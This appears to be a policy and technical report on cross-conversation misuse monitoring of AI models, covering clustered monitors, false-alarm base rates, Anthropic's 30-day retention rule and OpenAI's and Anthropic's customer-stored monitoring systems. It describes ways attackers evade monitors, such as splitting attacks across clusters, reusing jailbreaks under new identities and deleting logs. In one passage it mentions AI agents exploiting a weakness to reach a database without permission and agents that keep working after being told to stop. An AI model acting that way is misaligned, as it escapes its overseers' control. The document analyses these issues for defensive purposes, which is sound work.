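TwinGate also needs a lot of memory. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes could hold the vectors for about six million requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at the test's rate of 1,000 requests per second. The researchers found that merging similar entries let the system work nearly as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic, so the same processor could cover nearly seven hours. More hardware would extend this further, but the monitor could still look back only as far as the provider's retention period allowed.

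#### Reviewing groups of suspicious requests

The 2026 study by Brown and colleagues also groups requests across accounts, but uses a language model to decide whether they belong to one attack. An ordinary monitor first scores each new request for suspicion. The system then places the request in a cluster of similar ones from other users. If the cluster has accumulated enough suspicion, or if the new request is suspicious by itself, the language model reads the most suspicious requests together and makes the decision.

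Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system refuses any request that scores above 0.8 and reviews a cluster when its three highest scores add up to more than 1.5. Three requests from different accounts score 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50. The system would not refuse any of them individually, but their total of 1.55 would trigger a review. Reviews are rare, so about 99 per cent of requests had almost no extra delay.

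The researchers tested the system on 50 simulated attacks based on hacking exercises, which they hid among ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge for both the ordinary monitor and the new system.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
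| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The grouped monitor did better in both settings and caught attacks about 30 per cent earlier. Both monitors did worse as harmless traffic grew. In one stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, a refusal rate of 1.47 per cent would mean about 400 mistaken refusals. Attacks make up far less than 1 per cent of traffic on real services.

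Six people also spent two months trying to defeat the system, with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters and that old, ambiguous items stayed in memory and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both problems but say a determined attacker can still hide some evidence.

In the exercise, the system also caught repeated jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to do, because people reused variants of an attack under different user IDs. The flagging rate kept rising as related activity built up in other sessions, but within a single conversation it stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens. This is good evidence that records from other conversations provided information that reading more of the current one could not.

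#### A store that covers all customers

TwinGate accumulates evidence across the whole request stream, while Brown and colleagues' system does so within a cluster of requests drawn from that stream. Only the provider receives requests from all its customers, so either system would need a store that the provider controls, or can at least search, to cover all the relevant requests. A customer could run the same software on its own product's traffic but would miss activity elsewhere.

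An abuse-monitoring log could serve as that store, though it would have gaps where customers have ZDR agreements. TwinGate keeps vectors instead of text, but it computes them from users' prompts, so a ZDR agreement would need to specify whether the provider may keep them. Brown and colleagues' system keeps the suspicious text itself because the language model has to read it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

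A provider can't use AUC, catch rates and false-alarm rates alone to predict how many of its flags will be right, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of accounts that are harmful.

Suppose one account in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 80 per cent of harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. For every 10,000 accounts, it produces:

1 × 0.80 = 0.8 correct flags

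9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false flags

Fewer than 1 per cent of the monitor's flags are correct. In a test set where half the accounts were harmful, almost 99 per cent of its flags would be correct.

For a base rate *b*, a catch rate *c* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the general formula is:

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| False-alarm rate | False flags per 10,000 accounts | Share of flags that are right |
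|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 44% |
| 0.008% | 0.8 | 50% |

For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.008 per cent of harmless accounts, or one in 12,500. Catching more harmful accounts would hardly help. If the monitor caught all of them but still wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless accounts, the share of correct flags would rise only from 0.8 to 1 per cent.

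None of the experiments here reports a false-alarm rate close to 0.008 per cent. Their rates aren't directly comparable with the one in the example, since some are per request and others are per conversation or per user. But a harmless account usually sends many requests, so a low rate per request means a higher rate per account.

A second check can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a stronger model reviews every flag, clears 99 per cent of the false ones and keeps 90 per cent of the correct ones. That leaves 0.72 correct flags and one false flag per 10,000 accounts, so about 42 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. Brown and colleagues' design is attractive for this reason, since it uses a monitor that is cheap to run to select a few cases for a more careful judge. The gain is smaller if both checks make the same mistakes, for example by treating every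 security researcher as a hacker.

The base rate also affects what a provider can reasonably do with a flag. If 1 per cent of flags are right, automatic suspension would cut off about 100 innocent accounts for each harmful one. Human review would spare most of those accounts, but reviewers would read the private conversations of about 100 innocent people to find one offender.

### Knowing which requests belong together

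Stored history helps only if the service can tell which requests serve the same actor, as Sun and colleagues conclude in their August 2026 paper on identities that a service can't link.

They therefore ask anyone who claims that a stateful monitor works to report:

- the accumulation unit, and the evidence that requests in the same unit really belong together;
- whether the result changes when people use new identities, try again after a block or learn from earlier decisions;
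- what happens after the monitor blocks a request;
- how the monitor treats harmless users who ask for the same capabilities as the attackers.

The last item is included because a monitor can look successful when it stops attacks on a pharmacy's systems only by refusing everyone who asks about network security, including the pharmacy's own engineers. Tests on general traffic can miss this problem because few people in that traffic ask such questions.

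The experiments vary in how well they meet this standard. Shen and colleagues included harmless dialogues on the same technical subjects as the harmful ones. Brown and colleagues' 2026 study used ordinary coding and browsing sessions as its harmless traffic, so its false-alarm rates are weak evidence of how often the monitor would refuse people doing legitimate security work. Their 2025 study states its accumulation unit and the assumption behind it, but each of its simulated users kept one identity throughout.

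## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models

A provider can search for misuse across conversations only if someone has kept them, and under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement the provider does not keep the customer's conversations. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners, on the condition that prompts and responses be stored for 30 days, including those of ZDR customers. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, warned the firm's clients that using either model voided a negotiated ZDR agreement for that traffic, and that they could not opt out.

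Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology, some of which Anthropic lifts for Mythos users.

Most users noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer apps and from Claude chat for businesses. The rule affected only organisations that had arranged for Anthropic, or a cloud company selling access to Claude, not to keep their text.

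### How the rule works

The rule applies to a list of Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. The definition includes no test score or other measurable threshold, so a customer can't work out in advance whether the next model will be covered. By December 2026 the list had six models:

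| Date added | Open to all customers | Approved partners only |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 31 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list, so customers can still use it with ZDR.

If an organisation with retention turned off sends a request to Fable 5, the API rejects it and returns an error with an instruction to enable data retention. An administrator has to turn retention on and accept the terms before the organisation can use the model, so a developer can't accidentally start the storage of company data by typing a different model name.

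The administrator can do this for a single workspace, a subdivision of the organisation's account. The pharmacy chain could keep its refill assistant in a ZDR workspace and create a new workspace for programmers who want to use Fable 5.2 on the website's code. It couldn't use the default workspace for the programmers, because that always follows the organisation's setting. ZDR isn't available in any workspace that can access a Covered Model, so the programmers' requests to older models from the new workspace would also lose ZDR. The separation also depends on staff, because a programmer who pasted patient records into the new workspace to investigate a bug would put them into the 30-day store.

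Who holds the text depends on how the customer buys access. Anthropic holds it for customers of its own API and of Claude Platform on AWS. Text sent through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform stays in the cloud provider's environment. In Microsoft Foundry, customers set retention for each Azure subscription, so a company with zero data retention needs a separate subscription for Covered Models.

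A company that already stores its records with Amazon can use Bedrock without having another company hold its data. Anthropic refers Bedrock and Google customers to their cloud provider for details. This arrangement also splits up the evidence, and it is unclear how anyone would connect one attacker's accounts if Amazon held some of the requests and Google held others.

### Who can read the text, and what lasts longer

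Automated systems examine the stored text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no employee can read this text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter or suppress. Eligible organisations can also manage their own encryption keys and receive records of access. Anthropic says it will not train models on the data without permission.

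Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless the law requires keeping it or Anthropic's safety systems have flagged it. It may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years. A mistaken flag can also extend retention, and most flags may be mistaken when misuse is rare. Anthropic describes longer retention as rare but publishes no figure for how often it happens.

Its two support articles also differ slightly on the period, which one gives as 30 days and the other as "at least 30 days". A business that has promised its own clients deletion on day 31 would need to settle this in its contract.

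### What ordinary ZDR leaves behind

Anthropic now calls its standard zero-retention arrangement Legacy ZDR. It covers the Messages API and Claude Code when used with a business's API key. It doesn't cover the Claude Console, where developers try out prompts, or Claude for Excel. Each new organisation needs its own approval, even under the same account.

The arrangement also excludes some API features. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which process many requests together, for 29 days, and data from its code-execution containers for up to 30 days. Newer versions of its web search tool use code execution to filter results, so they are not eligible for ZDR by default. A developer who upgrades to one has to turn off the filtering to keep ZDR.

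Anthropic generally doesn't block these features for ZDR customers. A request to a Covered Model fails until someone turns on retention, but a request that runs code usually succeeds. Anthropic then stores the data under that feature's own rules, so customers have to check the rules for each feature they use.

Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR, to enforce its usage policy. A stored result might show that a request from the pharmacy chain scored high for a dangerous subject, but not include the request's wording. Anthropic can therefore still notice an account that repeatedly triggers its classifiers. But it can't read past requests that scored low, which may make up most of an attack divided into ordinary-looking tasks.

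### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, argues that checking each interaction and then discarding it isn't enough to catch misuse spread over several sessions and accounts. The monitoring experiments addressed the same problem. Anthropic's examples include state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and attempts to get past a refusal by sending hundreds of variations of one prompt.

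At launch, Anthropic also said that retention would help it reduce false positives, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. This is plausible, because a question about a software weakness may look alarming by itself but less so after a week of messages from the same engineer about repairing that software.

Anthropic says it needs to monitor even a bank's account for hacking because the person using it may not be an employee. If someone steals a pharmacy chain's API key, the thief's requests arrive under the name of a legitimate business. Anthropic can notice the change only if it has some record of how the chain normally uses Claude.

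Anthropic defended the rule in a risk report in August. In a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it predicted that the decision would be "unpopular" among customers used to having nothing stored and expected real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule. It still considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests.

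Anthropic's willingness to lose sales suggests that it believes the argument, though not that the argument is right. The report was also partly a defence of the company. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's report lists the retention policy among the benefits of having the company at the frontier of AI development.

### Customers' objections

Many customers with ZDR can't accept the risk on their own because the secrets belong to someone else. Law firms hold privileged material, banks hold non-public information about companies, and drug makers handle safety reports. Rules restrict who may see such material, and customers told Anthropic that any human reviewer had to be one of their own staff. For a law firm, a single Anthropic reviewer opening a flagged memo could be a serious problem, even if the access was carefully logged.

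According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms have been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That claim is too broad, because the GDPR lets a supplier store personal data under suitable terms. But a business may have promised its clients stricter privacy than the law requires.

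Contracts are a separate obstacle. Customers told Anthropic that when another company holds their data, they have to notify all their own customers and update agreements. If the pharmacy chain's contract with an insurer named every company allowed to store patient data, the chain would have to renegotiate it before using Fable 5 for that work. The data company Snowflake described confidentiality as a promise it makes to every customer, and said the hard part was offering frontier models "under the strictest data guarantees". Anthropic chose this statement for its announcement of a replacement system, so Snowflake's praise for that system is weak evidence, though its account of the obstacle is still useful.

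Microsoft had similar concerns, although it sells access to Claude. Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention requirement. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explained that if Anthropic's systems flagged customer data or corporate information, a rival company might gain access to it during an investigation.

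The rule also affects Microsoft's customers. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant, offers Fable 5 as a preview model that administrators must opt in to. Microsoft warns them that the model's provider controls the retained data, and that data may be processed outside their organisation's region.

Stored text can also be stolen. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes this point and adds that a court can demand it. Suppose a company sends 2,000 prompts a day. With 30-day retention, the store normally contains:

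30 × 2,000 = 60,000 prompts

An intruder who copied the retained text once would get a month of the customer's work, along with anything Anthropic had kept for longer. Encryption and access controls make this less likely, but deleting the text immediately would leave much less to steal.

The same article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on the model because retention would expose its private questions. A secret test loses its value if the company being tested obtains the questions, so the foundation's concern didn't depend on any privacy law.

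The article also criticises both Anthropic and OpenAI for not publishing their criteria for judging activity unsafe. A customer can't predict which of its prompts an Anthropic reviewer might read, or which Anthropic might keep for two years. Anthropic has a reason to keep some details private, since attackers would read them too, but customers have to accept its judgement.

Finally, customers can go elsewhere. In August OpenAI reaffirmed ZDR for approved business customers using its most capable models, and previewed a system meant to find patterns of misuse without giving its staff access to prompts. But OpenAI agrees with much of Anthropic's reasoning. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, told reporters that risks often emerge "when you look over time at multiple interactions". So the two companies mainly disagreed that month about whether the provider had to hold readable records itself.

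### Evidence that stored records catch more

The most direct support for the rule comes from Anthropic's August risk report. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had seen attackers use compromised accounts or API keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The summary doesn't include the number of cases, a description of them or how far back Anthropic had to look, so outsiders can't tell whether a few hours of records would have been enough.

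Anthropic's November 2025 report on the Claude Code hacking campaign gives more detail on what investigators can do with records. Anthropic attributed the espionage to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which broke into a few of its roughly thirty targets. After detecting suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, Anthropic spent ten days establishing the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. If it had deleted every prompt immediately, it might still have blocked a suspicious request, but it would have been much less likely to identify the earlier targets.

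Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes similar investigations. In one, Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that a Russian espionage group had targeted. In another, it examined several criminal groups that used their own tools and methods and appeared unconnected. It compared their approaches and aims and concluded that they belonged to the same overall operation, which a check on individual requests couldn't have established.

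However, these investigations don't show that Anthropic needed the new rule. The 2025 campaign took place about nine months before the rule began, so Anthropic must have used records it was already keeping. The September report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, all its misuse cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which ZDR customers can still use without retention.

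Anthropic could reply that Fable 5 had been available for less than three months of that period, and that its safeguards greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. It could also argue that waiting for a serious attack with a stronger model would be reckless. These are reasonable arguments for caution, but they don't show how much misuse occurs through ZDR accounts, which would be the best measure of what the rule adds. ZDR makes this hard to measure because the provider doesn't keep the text it would need to search.

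Stored text can also help when immediate checks fail. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests were off for 133 million conversations between Anthropic's models and outside contractors who gave feedback on the models (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The setting that turned the classifiers off also stopped the system from recording their flags, so there was no list of suspicious conversations to review.

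Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 examine the transcripts it had retained. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic could not have made this check without the transcripts, and a strict 30-day limit would have erased about ten of the eleven months of records.

### Why 30 days

Anthropic has published reasons for keeping records but not for choosing 30 days over seven or 90. An earlier version of its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* referred readers to a white paper with more detail on threats and privacy controls, but the current version does not mention the paper.

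Forrester noted that a White House executive order also uses a 30-day period. By its account, the order set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies to share models with the government before release, whereas the retention rule covers what customers type after release. Forrester offered no evidence that Anthropic chose 30 days because of the order.

A simpler explanation is that 30 days was already Anthropic's normal setting. The option administrators select in the Claude Console is called "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". The rule may just put ZDR customers on that existing schedule, which would be easy to operate but wouldn't show that 30 days is the right length for detecting attacks.

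The choice involves a trade-off. If activity is spread evenly over *D* days and the provider keeps *W* days of records, then on the last day it has at most this share of the activity:

share available = *W*/*D*, or all of it if *W* is at least *D*

| Length of activity | 7 days of records | 30 days of records | 90 days of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 days | 12% | 50% | 100% |
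| 120 days | 6% | 25% | 75% |

The first row roughly matches a case in Anthropic's September report, in which a criminal used a stolen AI API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A month of records would cover the whole attack period, while a week would cover only the end. For longer campaigns, Anthropic may also have older material that it had flagged. But a monitor may not need the full history to recognise an attack, and each extra day adds to the ordinary business text that someone could steal. To justify 30 days, Anthropic could publish how many attacks it detected using records that were one day, one week and three weeks old.

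### The position in December 2026

The 30-day rule is still the default for all six Covered Models. But since September, Anthropic has let selected customers use the Fable models with ZDR while it introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers store the monitoring data themselves. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system is in public beta.

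Anthropic no longer requires that it or a cloud provider hold the records, but it still argues that someone must keep them. As The Stack explained in September, customers using the new system must still store data that Anthropic's software can monitor. CX Today's headline that Anthropic had dropped the retention requirement therefore overstated the change.

The interim ZDR offer is harder to reconcile with that argument. It covers only customers' own internal business applications, so it excludes public products where strangers could misuse the model. It doesn't remove the danger of stolen credentials, which was Anthropic's reason for monitoring trusted businesses. Anthropic appears to have decided it could tolerate this risk for a few months with selected customers. Its classifiers still check their requests in real time, and it can change or withdraw the offer, including in response to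 misuse.

| Customer's arrangement | What happens to text sent to Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Standard terms | Anthropic or the cloud provider keeps it for 30 days, or longer in exceptional cases |
| Legacy ZDR without an exception | The customer must enable retention or choose a model that isn't covered |
| Interim ZDR | Anthropic doesn't ordinarily keep text from approved internal applications |
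| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customer storage | The customer keeps the monitoring data |

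## Provider software that monitors logs kept by the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a system in which the customer stores the text and the provider's software searches it for misuse. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta in November, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Both systems are for approved businesses that want to use the strongest models with zero data retention (ZDR). The companies' staff are not meant to read the stored text.

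### One request under Private Safety Processing

Suppose a programmer at the pharmacy chain asks an OpenAI model how the company's website checks passwords. This could be routine maintenance or the start of a break-in. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes what happens when the system finds a risk, and Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, summarises the setup guide. The request goes through these steps:

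1. OpenAI's model reads the request and writes a reply. Safety classifiers examine this one exchange, as they already did for ZDR customers.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and the reply.
3. The software writes the encrypted record to the chain's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where it expires after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.
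4. Automated systems compare the exchange with related ones, such as earlier questions about the same login page.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The chain receives the full alert.

The chain has to set up its storage to keep these records for the full 30 days. OpenAI began releasing the system to API customers in stages on 22 September, according to Convective.

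OpenAI doesn't save every exchange, which is better for privacy but can leave gaps in the evidence. Suppose someone splits an attack into ten requests that all look harmless to the classifier, and the sampling rule saves 5 per cent of such requests (an invented figure). The chance that it saves none of the ten is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If the system can compare only saved records, it needs at least two of the ten. The chance of that is:

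1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 9%

OpenAI could improve these odds by having its classifiers refer mildly suspicious exchanges as well, but then more of its customers' ordinary work would end up in the store.

In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. According to Convective, a vendor does not hold the data when the customer stores it, whereas with customer-controlled keys the vendor holds the data but cannot read it without those keys.

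#### How a customer-managed key works

A customer-managed key is an encryption key that the customer creates in its own cloud account and lets the provider use. If a PSP customer turns this option on, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the records.

OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ* describes the company's general system for such keys, which PSP may not follow in every detail. OpenAI encrypts the customer's data with a data key. The customer's key service encrypts the data key with a master key that OpenAI never holds, and OpenAI stores only the encrypted data key. To read the data, OpenAI sends the encrypted data key to the customer's service, which decrypts it and sends it back, and OpenAI uses it to decrypt the data.

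In a toy version, the data key is 417 and the master key is 650. The customer's service adds them and keeps the last three digits of 1,067, so OpenAI stores 067. When OpenAI needs to read a record, the service subtracts 650 from 1,067 and returns 417. If the customer withdraws permission, OpenAI can no longer turn 067 into the data key. (Real systems use a cipher instead of addition.)

Withdrawing permission may not take effect at once, because OpenAI keeps decrypted data keys in memory to avoid contacting the customer's service each time. It never writes these keys to storage.

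### The same request under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, manage the encryption keys, and restrict review to automated systems. Customers turn on each control separately, so storing the data in their own account doesn't by itself prevent Anthropic's staff from reviewing it.

If the programmer asks Claude Fable 5.2 the same question with all three controls on, Anthropic's software sends a record to the chain's storage. Anthropic calls this material Sealed Safety Data and says "not stored" under EFS means not stored by Anthropic. Pogorelec reports that customers keep both inputs and outputs in their own cloud, and that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The chain therefore has zero data retention on Anthropic's side, but it must also protect a new store of its employees' prompts.

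Anthropic's automated systems then analyse a rolling window of the chain's traffic. They look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive hacking or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials. The announcement doesn't give the length of the window, so it's unclear how slow an attack could be and still fit entirely within it.

If the systems find a threat, they create a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The chain's security team can collect it from the company's cloud storage or through an API, and load it into the software the team uses to gather security alerts from other systems. The team would open the chain's own records to find out what the programmer typed.

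Customers can use Amazon or Google storage, and Anthropic plans to add support for Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the safeguards, so its software does the monitoring instead of Anthropic's, and the data never leaves the provider's environment.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storage and for each read, write and transfer out. The bill therefore depends on how the monitor works. A monitor that reread a full 30-day window every day would read each record 30 times before it expired.

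Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers. A bank with an overnight security team can do more with a Safety Case than a small firm whose only administrator is away.

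### Who learns of an alert

OpenAI can use the category and severity of an alert to decide whether to restrict an account. Its staff don't get access to the text, even after the system flags it. The customer investigates in its own systems and can choose to send OpenAI relevant material, for example to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

Anthropic sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do next. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether it also receives a notice. Since customers can collect Safety Cases through an API, Anthropic may well be able to tell that a case exists, even though it contains no conversation text.

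Anthropic's classifiers still screen individual requests, and Anthropic keeps their results even under ZDR. It also controls access to its models, so it could suspend the chain's account based on those results.

It is less clear whether Anthropic could keep any of the text. Under its current documentation, Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years, with no exception for EFS. This seems to conflict with the promise that Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. The two-year rule may apply only to text that a classifier flags before the transfer, but a law firm would want its contract to make this clear.

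The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that under OpenAI's approach, the customer holds the case and the vendor holds the alert, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Under EFS, the customer also holds the case, and is the only party Anthropic has promised to alert.

### OpenAI's exceptions to zero retention

OpenAI reserves the right to stop particular customers from using a model with zero data retention, after notifying them in writing. It has two arrangements for such cases.

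Under Private Retention with PSP (formerly Eyes Off), OpenAI manages encrypted logs that its staff can't review unless the law requires it. OpenAI may save flagged content and a sample of other requests in these logs for automated review.

Safety Retention applies when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI's staff may then read content that its classifiers have flagged as a possible violation, while retention of the customer's other content doesn't change. If OpenAI suspected that someone at the pharmacy chain was using a model to build malware, it could read the flagged prompts without also collecting every refill question.

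The exception for images that may show child sexual abuse applies under all of these arrangements, because OpenAI has a legal duty to report apparent abuse material. If the classifier wrongly flagged a parent's photo of a child's rash, a reviewer at OpenAI could see it even though the pharmacy chain had ZDR.

### What customers give up under Anthropic's system

Customers on the new system, EFS ZDR, can't submit new jobs through Anthropic's batch interface. ZDR customers on the older terms can, if they accept that Anthropic will store the batch. If the pharmacy chain normally processed 5,000 refill reminders as one overnight batch, it would have to send them individually or use a workspace with different terms.

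Claude Managed Agents sessions are also unavailable under EFS ZDR. The chain can still build agents with the ordinary API, but it has to run the agent loop and keep the session log itself, so it loses the durable log that makes hosted agents easier to investigate. Turning off Anthropic's human review also makes batches and hosted sessions unavailable, even without the rest of EFS ZDR.

On Anthropic's strongest models, a customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs, which force a reply into a fixed format. A program that relies on every reply having a patient number and a refill date in set fields would need its own way to check them.

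File storage and code execution remain available, but the arrangement does not cover them, and neither do the older ZDR terms. The chain could therefore send its monitoring records to its own cloud and still have patient data on Anthropic's servers because one developer used one of these features.

### How the arrangements compare

The table shows what the provider can do under each arrangement. The customer can also keep its own records and block its own users in every case.

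| Arrangement | Who can monitor across requests | Who can reconstruct events later | Who can enforce the provider's rules | Who can read the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retention | The provider | The provider, usually for 30 days | The provider | Approved provider staff |
| ZDR without the new systems | The provider only in a limited way, from saved classifier results | The customer, if it kept a record | The provider, mainly from checks on single requests | The customer's staff |
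| ZDR with PSP | OpenAI's software, using saved exchanges | The customer | OpenAI, using the alert's category and severity | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |
| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's software | The customer, if it kept a record, and OpenAI if the law requires it | OpenAI | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers, for flagged content |
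| EFS with all three controls | Anthropic's or the cloud provider's software | The customer | The customer acts on the flag; Anthropic can still restrict access | The customer's staff |

The image exception applies to every OpenAI arrangement in the table, and the legal exceptions to ZDR still apply to both companies. The two-year rule for flagged sessions could also change the last entry for EFS.

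### Four situations

#### Stolen credentials

Suppose a thief copies the pharmacy chain's API key and uses it to attack other companies. The chain holds the records, but that doesn't matter much here because it has every reason to cooperate. Under EFS, the security team can cancel the key as soon as it receives the flag.

If the flag arrives at two in the morning and nobody reads it until nine, the thief can continue the attack for another seven hours. OpenAI could act sooner on a severe alert, but blocking the whole account might also shut down the refill assistant overnight.

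The problem is harder if the thief has keys from ten companies. Pogorelec describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation targeted roughly 50 organisations. If an attacker spread such an operation over ten customers' accounts, each customer would have only part of the evidence. The monitoring software could connect the parts only if it combined data from several customers' stores or kept some derived data of its own.

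OpenAI and Anthropic both want to detect misuse that spans accounts, but neither company has said in its announcement whether its software can combine evidence from different customers, which may be competitors. The systems described by Sun and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues can combine such evidence because the provider keeps one store for everyone. The separation between cloud providers could make combining evidence even harder on Bedrock and Google Cloud.

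The monitoring records are also a target for attackers. A thief with only an API key can send requests, but one who breaks into the chain's cloud account might read or delete a month of records. The chain should therefore keep the records and their encryption key where the programmers and servers that use the API can't access them.

#### An employee acting alone

If an employee uses Claude to look for weaknesses in a competitor's website, the employer is well placed to investigate. Its security team can find out whose account sent the requests, check what that person's job involves, and talk to their manager. Anthropic found that many large companies already monitored their staff for such risks and wanted help extending that monitoring to AI agents.

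The arrangement fails if the employee controls the alerts. For example, someone on the security team could receive a Safety Case about their own requests and close it. With PSP, OpenAI would also know the alert's category and severity, so one person at the chain couldn't hide it completely. An EFS customer could get a similar safeguard by sending every case to two teams, such as security and internal audit.

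An AI agent can cause the same kind of trouble without any employee intending it. According to Pogorelec, the EFS monitor can help identify agents that exploit a software weakness to get into an internal database without permission. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps working after being told to stop. The employer has the advantage here too, because it knows what task it gave the agent and can shut off access to company systems.

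#### A customer that breaks the rules or deletes its logs

Both systems are weakest when the customer is the attacker. Companies need approval before they can use either system, which should keep out many bad actors, but an approved company can change owners or hide its purpose.

Under EFS, a dishonest customer would learn from a flag which of its activities the monitor had detected, and could then change its methods. Anthropic would have to rely on its checks of individual requests, which miss attacks split into harmless-looking tasks, or on whatever limited information it receives about Safety Cases.

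OpenAI would at least learn that a customer had a severe alert, and it could block the account. Proving what the customer did would be harder, since a guilty customer has no reason to share its records. OpenAI could move the customer to Safety Retention and read flagged content from then on. But it has to give written notice first, and the customer could then stop before OpenAI had collected anything.

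A dishonest customer can also delete the evidence. OpenAI prohibits early deletion, so it would have grounds to act. It could use its index to detect that a record has disappeared, but it couldn't recover the contents because it has no copy. The customer could also make the records unreadable to OpenAI by disabling the encryption key, though that would be easy to notice too.

The Stack reported in September that Anthropic's customers can store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic says effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", but its announcement doesn't state a minimum. If a company could choose to keep data for only three days, it could follow the rules and still delete the records of most of a month-long attack before the monitor detected the pattern.

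Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes a programme that gives customers access for some security work, with levels called Defense Access and Red Team Access (a red team attacks a system to test its defences). Participants must accept data retention unless their organisation already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. Those who use the programme through Amazon Bedrock must have EFS.

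#### A false alarm

If the pharmacy chain hires a specialist to try to break into its website, and the specialist asks a model for help, the requests may look just like a real attack. With EFS, the Safety Case goes to people who can confirm that the test was scheduled and close the case without showing Anthropic any confidential text.

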